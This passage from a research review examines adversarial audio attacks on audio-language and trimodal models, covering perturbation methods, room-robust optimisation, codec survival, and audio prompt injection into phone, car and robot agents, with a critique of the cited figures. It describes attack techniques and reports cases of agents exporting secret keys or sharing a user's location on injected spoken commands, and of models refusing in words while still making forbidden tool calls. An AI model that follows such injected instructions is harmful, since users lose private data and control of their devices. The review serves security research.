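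Two rows of the table also conflict with the accuracy figures in the same preprint. If the attack on attention to the picture had spoiled 18.72% of the correct answers, accuracy would be at most about 82%, but the preprint gives 92%. The random-attention row has the same problem. Both attacks were weak by either measure, but their exact success rates are unreliable.

### Is the encoder the weakest point?

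Hussain and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the critical weakness, because attacking it worked far better than attacking any later stage alone. They trained each attack on 2,000 videos for 300,000 steps. But when the attack on the probability of the correct answer was trained on 10,000 videos for 500,000 steps, its success rate rose from 10.27% to 93.15%. It reached 87% with only 1,000 videos and 372,000 steps. The encoder may therefore be the quickest stage to attack rather than the weakest.

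The preprint concludes that longer optimisation matters more than more data. Some of the runs fit that conclusion. With 20,000 videos, for example, the success rate rose from 1.93% after 200,000 steps to 73.64% after 400,000. But a run with 1,000 videos reached 64.07% in 200,000 steps, while one with 2,000 videos reached only 10.27% in 300,000. According to the preprint, success rates are sensitive to the random starting conditions. Single runs can't separate that effect from the effects of data and training time.

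The team also aimed some of the losses at only part of VideoLLAMA2's language model, which has 28 layers.

| What the loss targets | Layers 1–10 | Layers 11–18 | Layers 19–28 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to the sound | 39.75% | 11.98% | 2.04% | 56.21% |
| Less attention to the picture | 2.25% | 27.92% | 2.20% | 18.72% |
| Internal vectors | 32.85% | 2.90% | 2.62% | 15.13% |

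Attacks on how the model uses sound worked best in the early layers, and the attack on attention to the picture worked best in the middle ones. Targeting the last ten layers achieved almost nothing. Including all layers increased success substantially only for the attack on attention to the sound, although according to the preprint this holds generally. The other two attacks did worse with all layers than with the best group alone, perhaps because the extra layers pulled the optimisation towards changes that did not affect the answer.

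### How loud the perturbations are

According to the abstract, attacks can succeed at low perceptual distortion, for which one criterion is a scale-invariant ratio of at least 0 decibels. That criterion allows the added sound to be as powerful as the soundtrack. The combined attack has a ratio of −6.23 decibels, so its added sound is about four times as powerful as the soundtrack. For the attack on the probability of the correct answer, the added sound is about 14 times as powerful. The ratio is a fair measure here because the attack only adds a sound and adjusts the overall volume.

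The abstract's other criterion is a spectrogram LPIPS of at most 0.08. No attack that meets both criteria succeeded on more than 56.21% of AVQA questions, so the 96% success rate and the low distortion come from different attacks. A perturbation only 0.33 decibels weaker than the soundtrack also isn't faint.

Loudness alone does not explain the results. The most powerful perturbation in the first table was the least successful on AVQA, so the computed shape of the sound clearly matters. But the preprint includes no test of an ordinary sound of equal strength, such as the original bells. That test would be particularly useful for the AVSD descriptions, where even the weakest attack succeeded 41.53% of the time. Another language model judged whether those descriptions were correct, and any loud sound might change the wording enough to reverse some verdicts.

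The experiments also don't show how well a fainter version would work. The team trained the encoder attack until it stopped improving, with amplitude limits of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 of full scale, and it succeeded on 49.2%, 51.89% and 73.51% of the questions, respectively. The lowest limit is 60 times the one at which Ma's clip could still silence Qwen2-Audio.

### Other models and other kinds of sound

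A sound built for one trimodal model had little effect on the others. An attack targeting the probability of the correct answer, built on VideoLLAMA2, succeeded on 10.27% of questions with that model, 4.61% with Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.62% with Qwen3-Omni. But this test used the weak version of the attack rather than the one that reached 93.15%, so there was little success to transfer.

Attacks built for the Qwen models also mostly failed. White-box attacks with the same loss succeeded on only 5.10% of questions on Qwen2.5-Omni and 4.40% on Qwen3-Omni, hardly more often than the sound built for VideoLLAMA2 did. The results are therefore weaker evidence about transfer than about how little this training affected either Qwen model.

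The encoder attack showed a similar pattern. It reduced the average cosine similarity between clean and altered vectors to 0.50 on VideoLLAMA2's own encoder, but the figure stayed at 0.62 or higher on the other encoders. Attacks built for the Qwen encoders lowered the cosine only to 0.74 and 0.93 on their own targets. VideoLLAMA2 uses a different type of encoder from the Qwen models, so its severe failure may be a weakness of that design and not of trimodal models in general.

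Transfer to speech recognition was much stronger. Hussain and colleagues added the sounds built on VideoLLAMA2 to speech and gave it to Whisper. The encoder attack raised the word error rate by 96 percentage points. Their figures suggest that Whisper responds to more than the strength of the distortion, which they consider the main factor. The attack on attention to the picture was almost as strong as the encoder attack by both distortion measures but raised the error rate by only 10 points. The combined attack was stronger than either and raised it by 49.

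Even on VideoLLAMA2, a perturbation worked well only on the kind of video it was built for, so an attacker must know at least what kind of video the victim will use. The combined attack's success rate fell from 96.03% on everyday videos to 13.80% on music videos. An encoder attack trained on music videos succeeded on 89.07% of questions about music videos but only 2.30% of questions about everyday videos.

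### The simulated rooms

In the preprint, all the attacks reached the models as files. The published version adds a fourth model and a simulation of room acoustics, and still reports 96% as the highest success rate. The simulation adds a room's echoes to the sound by convolution, the operation that AudioHijack used to disguise its changes. Hussain and colleagues write in their abstract that the perturbations "remain effective" under these conditions, but the abstract gives no success rate for them, so the 96% can't be taken as a result for sound played in a room.

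Besides echoes, the preprint listed background noise, the uneven frequency response of loudspeakers and microphones, and lossy compression as obstacles to a physical attack. *Room for Error* (Cullen, Marchant and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have left out important acoustic details because attacks are hard to test physically on a large scale. For audio-language models, at least, there is direct evidence from real playback. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan et al., 2026) found that adversarial background noise played through the air made the models' answers worse.

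### Why a correct picture does not rescue the answer

A trimodal model does not work out one answer from the picture and another from the sound and then compare them. It places the vectors for both in one sequence with the question, and each new token of the answer draws on a weighted mixture of them. In the standard form of attention, the weight of vector $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

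where $s_i$ is a score for how relevant that vector seems. Suppose there is one picture vector and one sound vector with equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.5. If an attack raises the score of the sound by 2, its weight becomes 0.88 and the picture's falls to 0.12, although nothing about the picture has changed.

In VideoLLAMA2, the combined attack shifted attention toward the sound. On the preprint's scale of average attention per layer and token (not a percentage), the sound scored 9.0 and the picture 15.5 in clean videos. Under the attack, the sound rose to 29.2 and the picture fell to 13.3. The model still used the picture, but the sound had a much larger share in the answer.

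Attention is only part of the explanation, because two of the attacks produced almost the same attention scores but very different results. The encoder attack gave scores of 13.6 for the sound and 14.0 for the picture, and spoiled 89% of the correct answers. The attack on internal vectors gave 13.6 and 14.4, and spoiled 15%. The difference in results must come largely from what the sound vectors contained. A model can give the picture its normal weight and still answer wrongly if the sound vectors strongly indicate something else.

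Many AVQA questions require both sound and sight. For instance, if a video shows a parked car and a dog facing away from the camera, only the sound reveals which one is making the noise. A person watching without the sound could not answer such questions either, so the high success rate on AVQA partly reflects the choice of questions.

The AVSD descriptions are a better test of whether sound can override vision. The judging instructions cover the people, actions, objects and setting in the video, nearly all of which are visible. The combined attack still made 59.48% of the correct descriptions incorrect. Without a control sound, we can't tell how much of that came from the attack's design, but some added sound can evidently spoil a description of what is visible.

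*Probing Audio-Visual Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models through the Lens of Audio* (2026) finds that current trimodal models don't combine sound and sight robustly, even without an attack. Across the models it tested, scores on basic listening tasks correlated at 0.945 with accuracy on questions that need both, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This doesn't prove that poor listening causes the wrong answers, since better models may do better at everything. But if listening is the bottleneck, as the paper argues, an attacker who corrupts the sound targets the skill where the model has the least room for error.

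A person who saw a kitchen but heard church bells might suspect that the soundtrack was wrong. VideoLLAMA2 gave its wrong answers with almost the same confidence as its right ones. Hussain and colleagues call for defences that check whether sound and picture agree. Ordinary training probably does little to teach this check, because sound and picture match in most videos and a model can do well by relying on both.

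## Do the attacks still work when the sound is played in a room?

Apart from the ultrasound attacks, most of the attacks on audio-language models described so far used audio files fed directly to the model. A perturbation usually stops working when played aloud if the attacker hasn't accounted for the loudspeaker, room and microphone. Sounds designed with these in mind have worked on audio-language models from up to three metres away, though less often as the distance grows.

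### From the file to the recording

Roughly, the recording that reaches the model is

$$y(t) = C\big[(m * r * \ell * s)(t-\tau) + b(t)\big],$$

where $s$ is the attacker's file and $*$ stands for convolution, the weighted sum of samples that AudioHijack used to imitate echo. Here the weights come from the loudspeaker ($\ell$), the room ($r$) and the microphone ($m$). The sound arrives after a delay $\tau$ that the attacker doesn't know, mixed with all the other sound in the room, $b$. $C$ stands for whatever the device or network then does to the recording, such as compressing it.

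Echo is one of the main reasons that attacks fail in a room, according to earlier studies cited in *AudioJailbreak* (2025), a paper on attacking audio-language models. The room impulse response $r$ is what a microphone would record if the loudspeaker made a single sharp click. The click arrives first, followed by its reflections from the walls, ceiling and furniture. At the usual sampling rate for speech, an echo that takes half a second to die away mixes up to 8,000 earlier samples into each recorded one.

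Reflections in a room strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. If one reflection travels 17 centimetres further than the direct sound, it arrives half a cycle late at 1,000 Hz and partly cancels the direct sound, but at 2,000 Hz it arrives a full cycle late and strengthens it. The pattern changes when someone moves the phone a few centimetres. Speech stays intelligible because it carries the same information in many ways, but a computed perturbation depends on thousands of tiny changes adding up, which the reflections disrupt.

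Timing matters because the software cuts the recording into short windows, counted from its start. If the attack begins a few milliseconds later than planned, every window contains a slightly different piece of it.

Turning up the volume helps against background noise but not against echo, because the echo gets louder too. Echo is a bigger problem at a distance, because moving from one metre to three weakens the direct sound by about 9.5 decibels while the echo stays almost as strong.

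### Preparing one sound for many rooms

The standard remedy is to build the sound so that it works under many random distortions. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the method, called expectation over transformation, for images and printed objects that had to fool a model from many angles. For sound, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[L\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\,t\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon,$$

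where $T$ is a distortion drawn at random from a collection $\mathcal{T}$, and the rest is as in the basic attack. At each step, the attacker distorts the current sound in a few random ways, computes the loss for each version and follows the average gradient. A change that helps in one room and hurts in another tends to cancel out, which leaves the changes that help in most rooms.

Researchers first simulated room acoustics in attacks on speech recognition. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) averaged over impulse responses recorded in different places. Qin and colleagues instead calculated impulse responses from a room's dimensions, its reverberation time and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. *Imperio* (2019) built the convolution with the impulse response into the recogniser as an extra layer, which it used only during optimisation because the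 real room alters the sound during playback.

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* also accounted for unknown timing. It made eight copies of the sound, gave each the echo of a different simulated room, and started each at a random moment. It kept the version that worked in most of the eight rooms.

Robustness usually costs stealth, and listeners in Qin's study easily noticed the clips built for rooms.

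### A laptop playing to a phone

Sadasivan et al. tested this approach with white-box access to Qwen2-Audio. They computed a four-second noise meant to make the model write a chosen phrase, played it from an HP Chromebook, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. They compared sounds built with three kinds of random distortion. Time shifts cut the sound at a random point and swap the two parts. Added noise imitates a noisy room. Spectral masking deletes random frequency bands, so that the attack can't depend on any one band surviving the loudspeaker and microphone.

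| Distortions used to build the sound | Replies containing the phrase |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and added noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and spectral masking | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

The team's sounds had worked in every setting when supplied as files, but playing them through the air over a short distance could cut their success rate to 0%, as the first row shows. The paper concludes that spectral masking is the key factor, which fits the table, although the team never tested masking alone.

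Each percentage comes from ten replies that the model generated with different random seeds, apparently from a single recording. The percentages therefore measure how consistently the model responds to a recording that worked, not how often the attack would work if the sound were played again. With only ten replies, the difference between 70% and 100% could be due to chance.

The attack worked even though Sadasivan's team did not simulate echo. The laptop may have been close enough to the phone for the direct sound to be much louder than the echo, but the paper gives neither the distance nor the volume. Changing the recording's sampling rate or applying full-strength noise reduction or compression stopped the attack.

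The phrases included "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" and "Hey Qwen, send money to X". Both worked every time as files, but the paper identifies only "Hey Qwen" in its playback results. The model wrote this phrase even when instructed to ignore background noise.

A voice assistant normally has a separate detector that listens for the wake phrase, and the language model receives nothing until the detector responds. Getting the model to write "Hey Qwen" therefore doesn't show that the attack could wake a device. The team acknowledges that its test had no such detector and no password check for payments. The model also had no calendar or bank account to act on, so the experiment shows only that the attack can control the model's text.

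### Noise that spoils a user's request

The same team also tested an untargeted attack, in which a noise plays while someone is speaking. The noise $\delta$ pushes the audio encoder's output $E$ as far as possible from its output for clean speech:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

This requires calculations through only the encoder, which is much faster than using the whole model. The team optimised the noise on 100 speech clips together, so it doesn't depend on one particular sentence.

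They first tested the noise on 2,000 other clips, given to the model as files. With the noise capped at a tenth of full scale, 55% of the words differed from the model's transcript of the clean clip, compared with 21% for random noise of similar strength. With a cap ten times lower, the figures were 28% and 21%.

The playback test used recordings of 25 speech clips with the attack noise, with random noise and with no added noise, and the model transcribed each recording four times. The results are given as perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model's word predictions are. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, and 10 means that the model typically gives each word fragment a probability of about one in ten. The average perplexity was 1 for clean speech, 3 with random noise and 14 with the attack noise.

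The random-noise control makes this good evidence that the computed noise does more than ordinary noise, even after playback. But the results varied widely between transcripts, and the paper gives no word error rate for the played clips. In one of its examples, "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" became "Peter, look at the front of this dino." A user might take such a transcript for a simple mishearing, although software that monitored perplexity would have a warning sign.

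### One, two and three metres

*AudioJailbreak* gives the fullest results on distance. In the relevant test, a third party waits for a user to finish speaking, then plays a sound that makes the model answer with a rude refusal. Two loudspeakers stood on opposite sides of an iPhone 15 Plus, one playing the user's request and the other playing the attack. The room was 10 by 4 metres and had background noise from an air conditioner, a clock, traffic and people talking outside.

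Sounds built without simulated echo never worked in this room, even though the perturbation could be as large as an audio file can hold. The results below are for sounds optimised with simulated echo, using room impulse responses. They are averaged here over eight audio-language models, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Distance | Trials that worked | Requests on which at least one of ten trials worked |
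|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 78% (66–84%) | 99% (94–100%) |
| 2 metres | 60% (40–68%) | 81% (40–92%) |
| 3 metres | 37% (22–44%) | 60% (30–70%) |

The left-hand column is more relevant to an attacker who has only one chance, and the right-hand column to one who can try again whenever the user speaks.

The loudspeakers' position mattered as well as their distance from the phone. With both a metre away on the same side, the attack on Qwen-Audio worked at least once for 70% of requests, compared with 100% when the loudspeakers were on opposite sides.

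These tests used the least stealthy version of the attack, in which the altered sound is a spoken command to ignore the previous instruction and give the rude reply. People in the room would hear that command. The paper also reports on attacks disguised as music, everyday sounds or harmless speech, but only when given to the model as audio files. Played in a room, they might work less well than the obvious attack in the table.

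### Speech rebuilt with the error inside

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, attacked speech recognition by a different route. They did not add noise to the waveform. An encoder $E$ turned the speech into a list of features, the attack shifted those features slightly, and a vocoder $V$, a network that generates speech from features, rebuilt the sound:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = V\big(E(x)+\delta\big).$$

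They chose $\delta$ to make the correct transcript as improbable as possible for Whisper-small, a public model. They then played 100 altered sentences from three speakers through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The recogniser's word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for the unaltered sentences played in the same way. Ten volunteers who transcribed altered clips got 5.47% of the words wrong.

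Playback seems to have weakened this attack very little, since its word error rate on a different set of speech files was 75.43%. The attack's changes to the speech resemble differences in pronunciation, and a room that preserves speech may preserve them too. The vocoder alone is unlikely to have caused the errors, because the error rate on files was 6.6% when the team kept the vocoder but removed the part of the optimisation that attacks the recogniser.

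The test conditions were easy, however, because the phone faced the loudspeaker and the volume stayed fixed. Liao and colleagues leave other rooms, distances and devices to later work. The attacker also has to process the speech before playback, so the attack could be used on a broadcast or a recorded talk, but not on a person speaking live. The test did not include an audio-language model.

An attacker who can tamper with a recogniser's training can also train it to fail when it receives a particular sound. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) tested models trained this way, using loudspeakers one metre from the microphone. The trigger sound caused a word error rate of at least 80% on 204 recordings, whether it came from the same loudspeaker as the speech or from a second one, but it had a stronger effect when given to the models directly as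 an audio file.

### Compression on the way to the model

Phone calls, voice messages and streaming services compress sound, which removes many perturbations. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) treated compression as one more random distortion. During the main stage of the optimisation, they compressed the sound at every other step, using the common Opus format at a randomly chosen quality. Opus has no usable gradient, so they computed the loss on the compressed sound but calculated the gradient as if compression had changed nothing.

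Another attack perturbs the sound's internal representation in EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, instead of perturbing the waveform directly. On Qwen2-Audio, this attack produced the target text in 80% to 88% of trials after Opus compression at medium and high quality. A waveform attack trained the same way never exceeded 26%. The EnCodec attack also survived MP3 compression, which was not used in training, but on Qwen2-Audio it succeeded only 2% of the time after compression with AAC, another common format.

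Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to the frequencies at which each attack changes the sound. Their attack puts 88% of its energy below 4,000 Hz, where compression preserves the most detail, compared with 70% for the waveform attack. Both changes were fairly strong, with about a quarter of the power of the original sound. The test used no loudspeaker or microphone, which is realistic for an uploaded file but doesn't show whether the attacks would still work when played in a room.

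### Range, loudness and timing

The best measurements of audible attacks on audio-language models extend to three metres. Liu and colleagues also report isolated successes at up to five metres with commands in a foreign language. Direction can matter as much as distance. In Liu and colleagues' tests at half a metre, the average attack success rate fell from 69% when the source was directly in front of the device to 28% when it was at a right angle. Direction had much less effect on the near-ultrasonic attack in *Sirens' Whisper*, where one of the two success scores fell only from 0.78 to 0.70. The same score ranged from 0.68 to 0.78 across three recording devices.

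The largest gap in these results is how loud the attacks were. Sadasivan's and Liao's papers don't report the sound level at the phone, and neither does *AudioJailbreak* in its account of the room tests. An attack that works only when it is louder than the user's voice is a much smaller threat than one that works at the level of a quiet radio, and we can't tell from these results which kind these attacks are. The results also provide little evidence of how well a sound would work in a second room, because *AudioJailbreak* describes only one room and Liao's paper only one indoor setting.

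Exact timing seems to be a smaller obstacle. *AudioJailbreak* describes equipment built to detect the end of a user's request and start the attack, with an average delay of 25 milliseconds. In tests on Qwen-Audio, the attack still worked nearly every time with delays of up to 100 milliseconds, because the optimisation had included random delays.

Several of the most capable attacks have no playback results. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), which makes a speech model keep talking until it reaches its length limit, fed its altered recordings directly to the models. AudioHijack, from Chen and colleagues, is also untested in a real room, which would add its own echo to the artificial echo already in the recording.

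## What can happen when the listening model can act for its user?

If a model can use a phone, a bank account or a robot's motors, an instruction hidden in audio can lead it to act. For this to happen, the model has to pick up the sound, mistake it for a request from its user, choose a tool, pass any permission checks and run the tool. It may also store what it heard and act on it later.

Wang and colleagues follow this path in their October 2026 survey of audio agents that run at least partly on phones, home devices, cars and robots. They found that researchers mostly test the steps separately, so we know much less about how often an attack gets through all of them.

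### From a sound to an action

An instruction can work only if the agent is listening. Many assistants wait for a wake phrase, and some also estimate whether the speaker is addressing the device. An attacker can bypass the wake phrase by waiting until the user has started talking to the agent.

The agent then has to work out who made the request and whether that person may make it. Wang and colleagues write this as

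$$(\hat s, \hat d) = G(x,c), \qquad \hat a = P(\hat s, \hat d, u, c), \qquad a^* = P(s^*, d^*, u, c).$$

The function $G$ estimates the speaker $\hat s$ and the addressee $\hat d$ from the sound $x$ and the context $c$. The policy $P$ then allows the requested operation $u$ ($\hat a = 1$) or refuses it ($\hat a = 0$). The true speaker and addressee are $s^*$ and $d^*$, and $a^*$ is the same policy's output given these true values. Security fails when $\hat a = 1$ but $a^* = 0$. Even when the policy is sensible, a cloned voice can cause this by making $\hat s$ wrong, and a line from a television drama can cause it by making $\hat d$ wrong.

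An audio-language model may not make this check as a separate step, and this is where an injected instruction gains the most force. In one test by Liu and colleagues, the user asked an agent to build a software project while a second voice told it to send away the project's secret access keys. The model's written reasoning included "User intent is to steal API keys", and it then exported them. The reasoning correctly identified what the command would do but wrongly attributed it to the user. To the rest of the software, the command then looked like the user's own request.

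An agent's tools limit the damage it can do, since an agent without access to a bank can't transfer money. The model may also refuse a request that it recognises as harmful. But Wang and colleagues cite tests in which a model refused in words and still issued the forbidden tool call, so a spoken refusal doesn't prove that the model took no action. Tools can also bring in new instructions, as when a short spoken command makes the agent open a web page that contains a much longer set of them.

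A permission check can still stop the action, and it can run in ordinary software outside the model, where it doesn't matter how convincing the sound was. If a banking app demands a fingerprint for every transfer, the agent can't complete one by itself. Spoken confirmation offers less protection, because an attacker who can play a command can also play a "yes". In a statement about AudioHijack quoted by Futurism, Microsoft said that developers can add further layers of protection when they build a model into an application. They can, but this leaves the protection to each developer. Wang and colleagues also found that existing checks on tool use rarely consider who spoke or whether they were addressing the device.

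An attacker's instruction has to pass every step in turn, which helps the defender. If it passes each of five steps 80% of the time, it gets through all five only about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). But an agent that listens all day gives the attacker many chances. With five independent attempts at those odds, at least one would succeed about 86% of the time.

The harm depends partly on whether anyone can undo what the tool did. A user can turn the heating back down but can't take back a sent e-mail.

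If a model keeps memories between conversations, a single successful attack can have lasting effects. Wang and colleagues describe CarMem, a memory system for in-car assistants that stores a user's preferences and retrieves them in later conversations. Such a system might store a stranger's remark as the owner's preference. Researchers have planted false records in the memories of text-based agents just by sending ordinary queries. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes fabricated memories that stay inactive before influencing later sessions. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers have rarely tried such attacks on audio agents, so the danger, though plausible, is largely unmeasured.

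### Instructions played over the user's voice

The July 2026 study by Liu and colleagues tests what happens when a black-box attacker plays an instruction while the user is speaking to an agent. The model receives the mixture

$$y(t) = x_b(t) + \lambda\,\text{Boost}\big(x_{\text{adv}}(t)\big),$$

where $x_b$ is the user's speech, $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attack and $\lambda$ sets its strength. "Boost" raises the attack's energy and evens out its loud and quiet parts, so that more of it survives under the user's voice. The team also compressed the attack in time to fit it into the conversation. The paper doesn't report how loud the attacks were relative to the user.

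For the attack to work, the model must also treat the second voice as an instruction, so the team began each command with one of six phrases, such as a fake system notice. Announcing that the previous task was finished worked best, with an average attack success rate of 60.79%, while imitating the model's own reasoning worked worst, at 19.72%.

The benchmark contains 2,160 attack samples, made with synthetic voices and ten methods, across eight scenarios that include smart homes, finance, navigation and private data. The team tested 11 models in a sandbox with more than 50 simulated tools. Another language model, Qwen-Max, helped judge whether the agent had followed the attacker. The table below gives success rates in percent. The last column shows how often the agents still did what the user had asked. Without an attack, they did so about 76% of the time.

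| Method | What the method does | Success, all 11 models | Success, Gemini 3 Pro | User's request completed, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack | Puts the command on an ultrasonic carrier | 81.6 | 92.0 | 11.6 |
| High frequency | Moves the command above the range of hearing | 70.6 | 86.5 | 34.3 |
| Pulse | Turns it into noise-like pulses | 75.5 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Noise texture | Makes it resemble background noise | 49.0 | 74.0 | 18.1 |
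| Spectral scramble | Rearranges its frequencies | 33.0 | 66.0 | 33.1 |
| Spectral inversion | Swaps high and low frequencies | 7.6 | 26.0 | 42.2 |
| Whisper | Whispers it | 5.8 | 16.0 | 22.6 |
| Foreign language | Translates it | 72.4 | 90.5 | 17.1 |
| Dialect | Speaks it in dialect | 56.2 | 70.5 | 27.8 |
| Speed | Changes its speed | 42.3 | 78.5 | 27.1 |

The paper's headline figure of 69.10% is the average of the ten methods on Gemini 3 Pro, the most vulnerable of the 11 models. The average across all the models is 49.37%. For the eight methods that people can hear, the averages are 64% on Gemini 3 Pro and 43% across all the models. Each number in the success columns for a single model seems to come from 200 samples, which gives a margin of error of up to seven percentage points.

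The two inaudible methods did very well, but probably not by using real ultrasound. Ultrasound turns into speech only in a microphone's circuits, and the paper describes making the benchmark samples by computer, without a microphone. Ordinary speech files also can't hold ultrasound. The models were therefore almost certainly responding to the command in some audible-frequency form, perhaps a simulation of what a microphone would produce. The 92% for DolphinAttack reflects how readily Gemini 3 Pro followed a second instruction once it was in the recording, and is little evidence of how easily ultrasound gets into a phone.

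Foreign-language commands need no such conversion, and they worked almost as well on Gemini 3 Pro. Modern models understand many languages, so an attacker could use an ordinary loudspeaker to play a command in one that the people in the room don't understand.

Some attacks did harm even when the agent ignored the command. Whispered commands succeeded only 5.8% of the time, but the agents' completion rate for the user's own requests fell from about 76% to 23%. An attacker who only wanted to make an assistant useless could therefore use a method whose commands rarely succeed.

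An attack is more worrying when the agent also completes the user's request. The user then has little reason to check for anything else, whereas an unanswered request may make them suspect that something is wrong. With the high-frequency method, Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker in 86.5% of trials and completed the user's request in 51%. Those figures add up to 137.5%, so if they count the same trials, the model did both in at least 37.5% of them.

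### Are more capable models easier to hijack?

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate, at 26.95%, but it also completed the fewest ordinary requests when there was no attack, 42% compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Liu and colleagues call this a capability paradox, and suggest that models that process audio better also pick up more of the attacker's speech.

Across the 11 models, those that performed better on ordinary requests were generally easier to hijack. The correlation between ordinary performance and attack success is about 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed 93.5% of ordinary requests, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro, and followed only 45.1% of the injected ones. So a model can be just as useful as another and considerably harder to hijack, although the study doesn't explain what made the difference. A low attack success rate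 on a weak model is weak evidence of security, because the model may have failed to understand either speaker.

Attack success stayed level or rose as the attack covered more of the user's speech, so an attacker doesn't need to wait for a pause in the conversation. The models also completed fewer of the user's requests as the overlap increased, often below 20% when the attack covered more than three quarters of the user's speech.

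### Real microphones and a real phone

The physical tests used loudspeakers and microphones. The inaudible attacks weakened fastest with distance. For the foreign-language attack, the team reports one outcome for each of three additional models at two, three, four and five metres, and ten of the 12 attempts succeeded. The attack failed on one model at three metres but worked on it at four and five, so chance clearly affected the results. They show that the attack can work at those distances, but we can't derive a success rate from them.

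The angle test, in which attacks from the side worked less often, also has a limitation. The team describes playing the user's speech and the attack as one mixed recording. If both came from the same loudspeaker, moving it weakened the user's speech as much as the attack. In a real attack, the user would probably keep facing the phone, so an attacker off to one side would have to compete with a strong, direct voice.

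The best evidence about an actual product comes from the Doubao AI Smartphone, whose built-in assistant can operate apps for its owner. The team used it in the study with 20 volunteers, who each did ten trials per attack type for three types of attack, indoors and outdoors. For the inaudible attack, the team used a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker to send commands to the phone's own microphone. The phone carried out roughly 60% of these commands, and few volunteers noticed them. This is good evidence that ultrasound can still get commands into a recent phone agent during a conversation, though an attacker would have to hide the equipment.

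The noise-like and speech-based attacks also often succeeded on the phone, though the volunteers were more likely to hear them.

In a separate demonstration, the user asked only about the weather and a route, but the phone's assistant turned on live location sharing in a map app and texted the link to the attacker. A sound in a room had caused private data to leave the phone. This is only one case, however, and the conditions are unclear because the paper describes the office as noisy in one passage and quiet in another. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the Doubao and Qwen teams, but don't say that either team confirmed or fixed the problem.

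### Speakers, cars and agents that open files

Phone agents matter because they combine a microphone with access to much of their owner's life. La Nación names Google's Gemini Spark as a recent example of an agent with such broad access, but neither Liu's team nor the AudioHijack researchers tested it.

The 2017 ultrasonic attacks showed that an Amazon Echo could receive a hidden command, but Liu and colleagues say smart speakers and AI glasses still need testing against their newer attacks. Smart speakers also raise a different problem because several people share them. Even without an attacker, a speaker has to distinguish its user from everyone else in the room. Wang and colleagues cite one benchmark that tests whether models can attend to the intended speaker, and another on which models made mistakes about what to disclose to whom. Some newer systems make these decisions inside the home.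 DESAMO, a research system, runs its audio-language model on an embedded device, where it listens for events and controls appliances.

In a car, the driver shares a small space with passengers, a radio and other people's phones. SoundHound, a voice-AI company, has demonstrated an in-car assistant that runs on the vehicle's own chip. The DolphinAttack team reached an Audi's navigation system in 2017. A newer assistant with memory might also keep a false home address or preference after the trip. Wang and colleagues don't report a complete attack of this kind.

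Meeting assistants are designed to listen to strangers, and a participant can send them audio without playing it in the victim's room. If the assistant only writes minutes, an attack can only falsify them, though people may still act on the false version. If the assistant can also send invitations or e-mails, an attacker can try to trigger those too.

Agents that people run on their own computers may open attachments and web videos without asking, so an attack can arrive in a file that nobody listens to. These agents may also use models with public weights, which AudioHijack is well suited to attacking. Owners can limit the damage by giving an agent fewer permissions, but this also makes it less useful. Chen and colleagues did not test any finished product of this kind or any meeting assistant.

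### Robots

Li and colleagues argue that every ability added to a robot gives attackers a new target, and that errors in perception carry over into reasoning, planning and movement. An attacker can fool a face-recognition lock only through its sensor. If a robot also has memory and tools, the attacker can plant a false memory or redirect a tool, which may make the robot move. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on defending such robots, lists speech transcription among the routes by which hostile instructions reach them, along with web pages, the robot's memory and other agents.

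*RIPA* (2026) traces how a spoken command passes through robots running ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. A microphone picks up the command, Whisper transcribes it, and a language model turns the transcript into movement instructions. The researchers used synthetic speech that anyone nearby could hear, and kept the transcript the same in every run. This tests how a language model responds to an injected sentence, but not whether a robot would transcribe the sentence correctly across a noisy room.

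An attacker may prefer to make a robot stop. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) studies this kind of attack and names Unitree's Go2 robot dog as a commercial robot with a language model at its core. According to *AuthGuard-R*, an attacker can keep a robot stopped or distracted with false but plausible warnings. The attack exploits behaviour that developers want, because a robot that ignored a shout of "watch out" would be dangerous. Training robots to be more cautious could make the attack easier.

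There is much less evidence that a hidden sound has caused a robot to injure someone. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a false "move left" command near a staircase makes a robot fall.

### Models that respond to one person's voice

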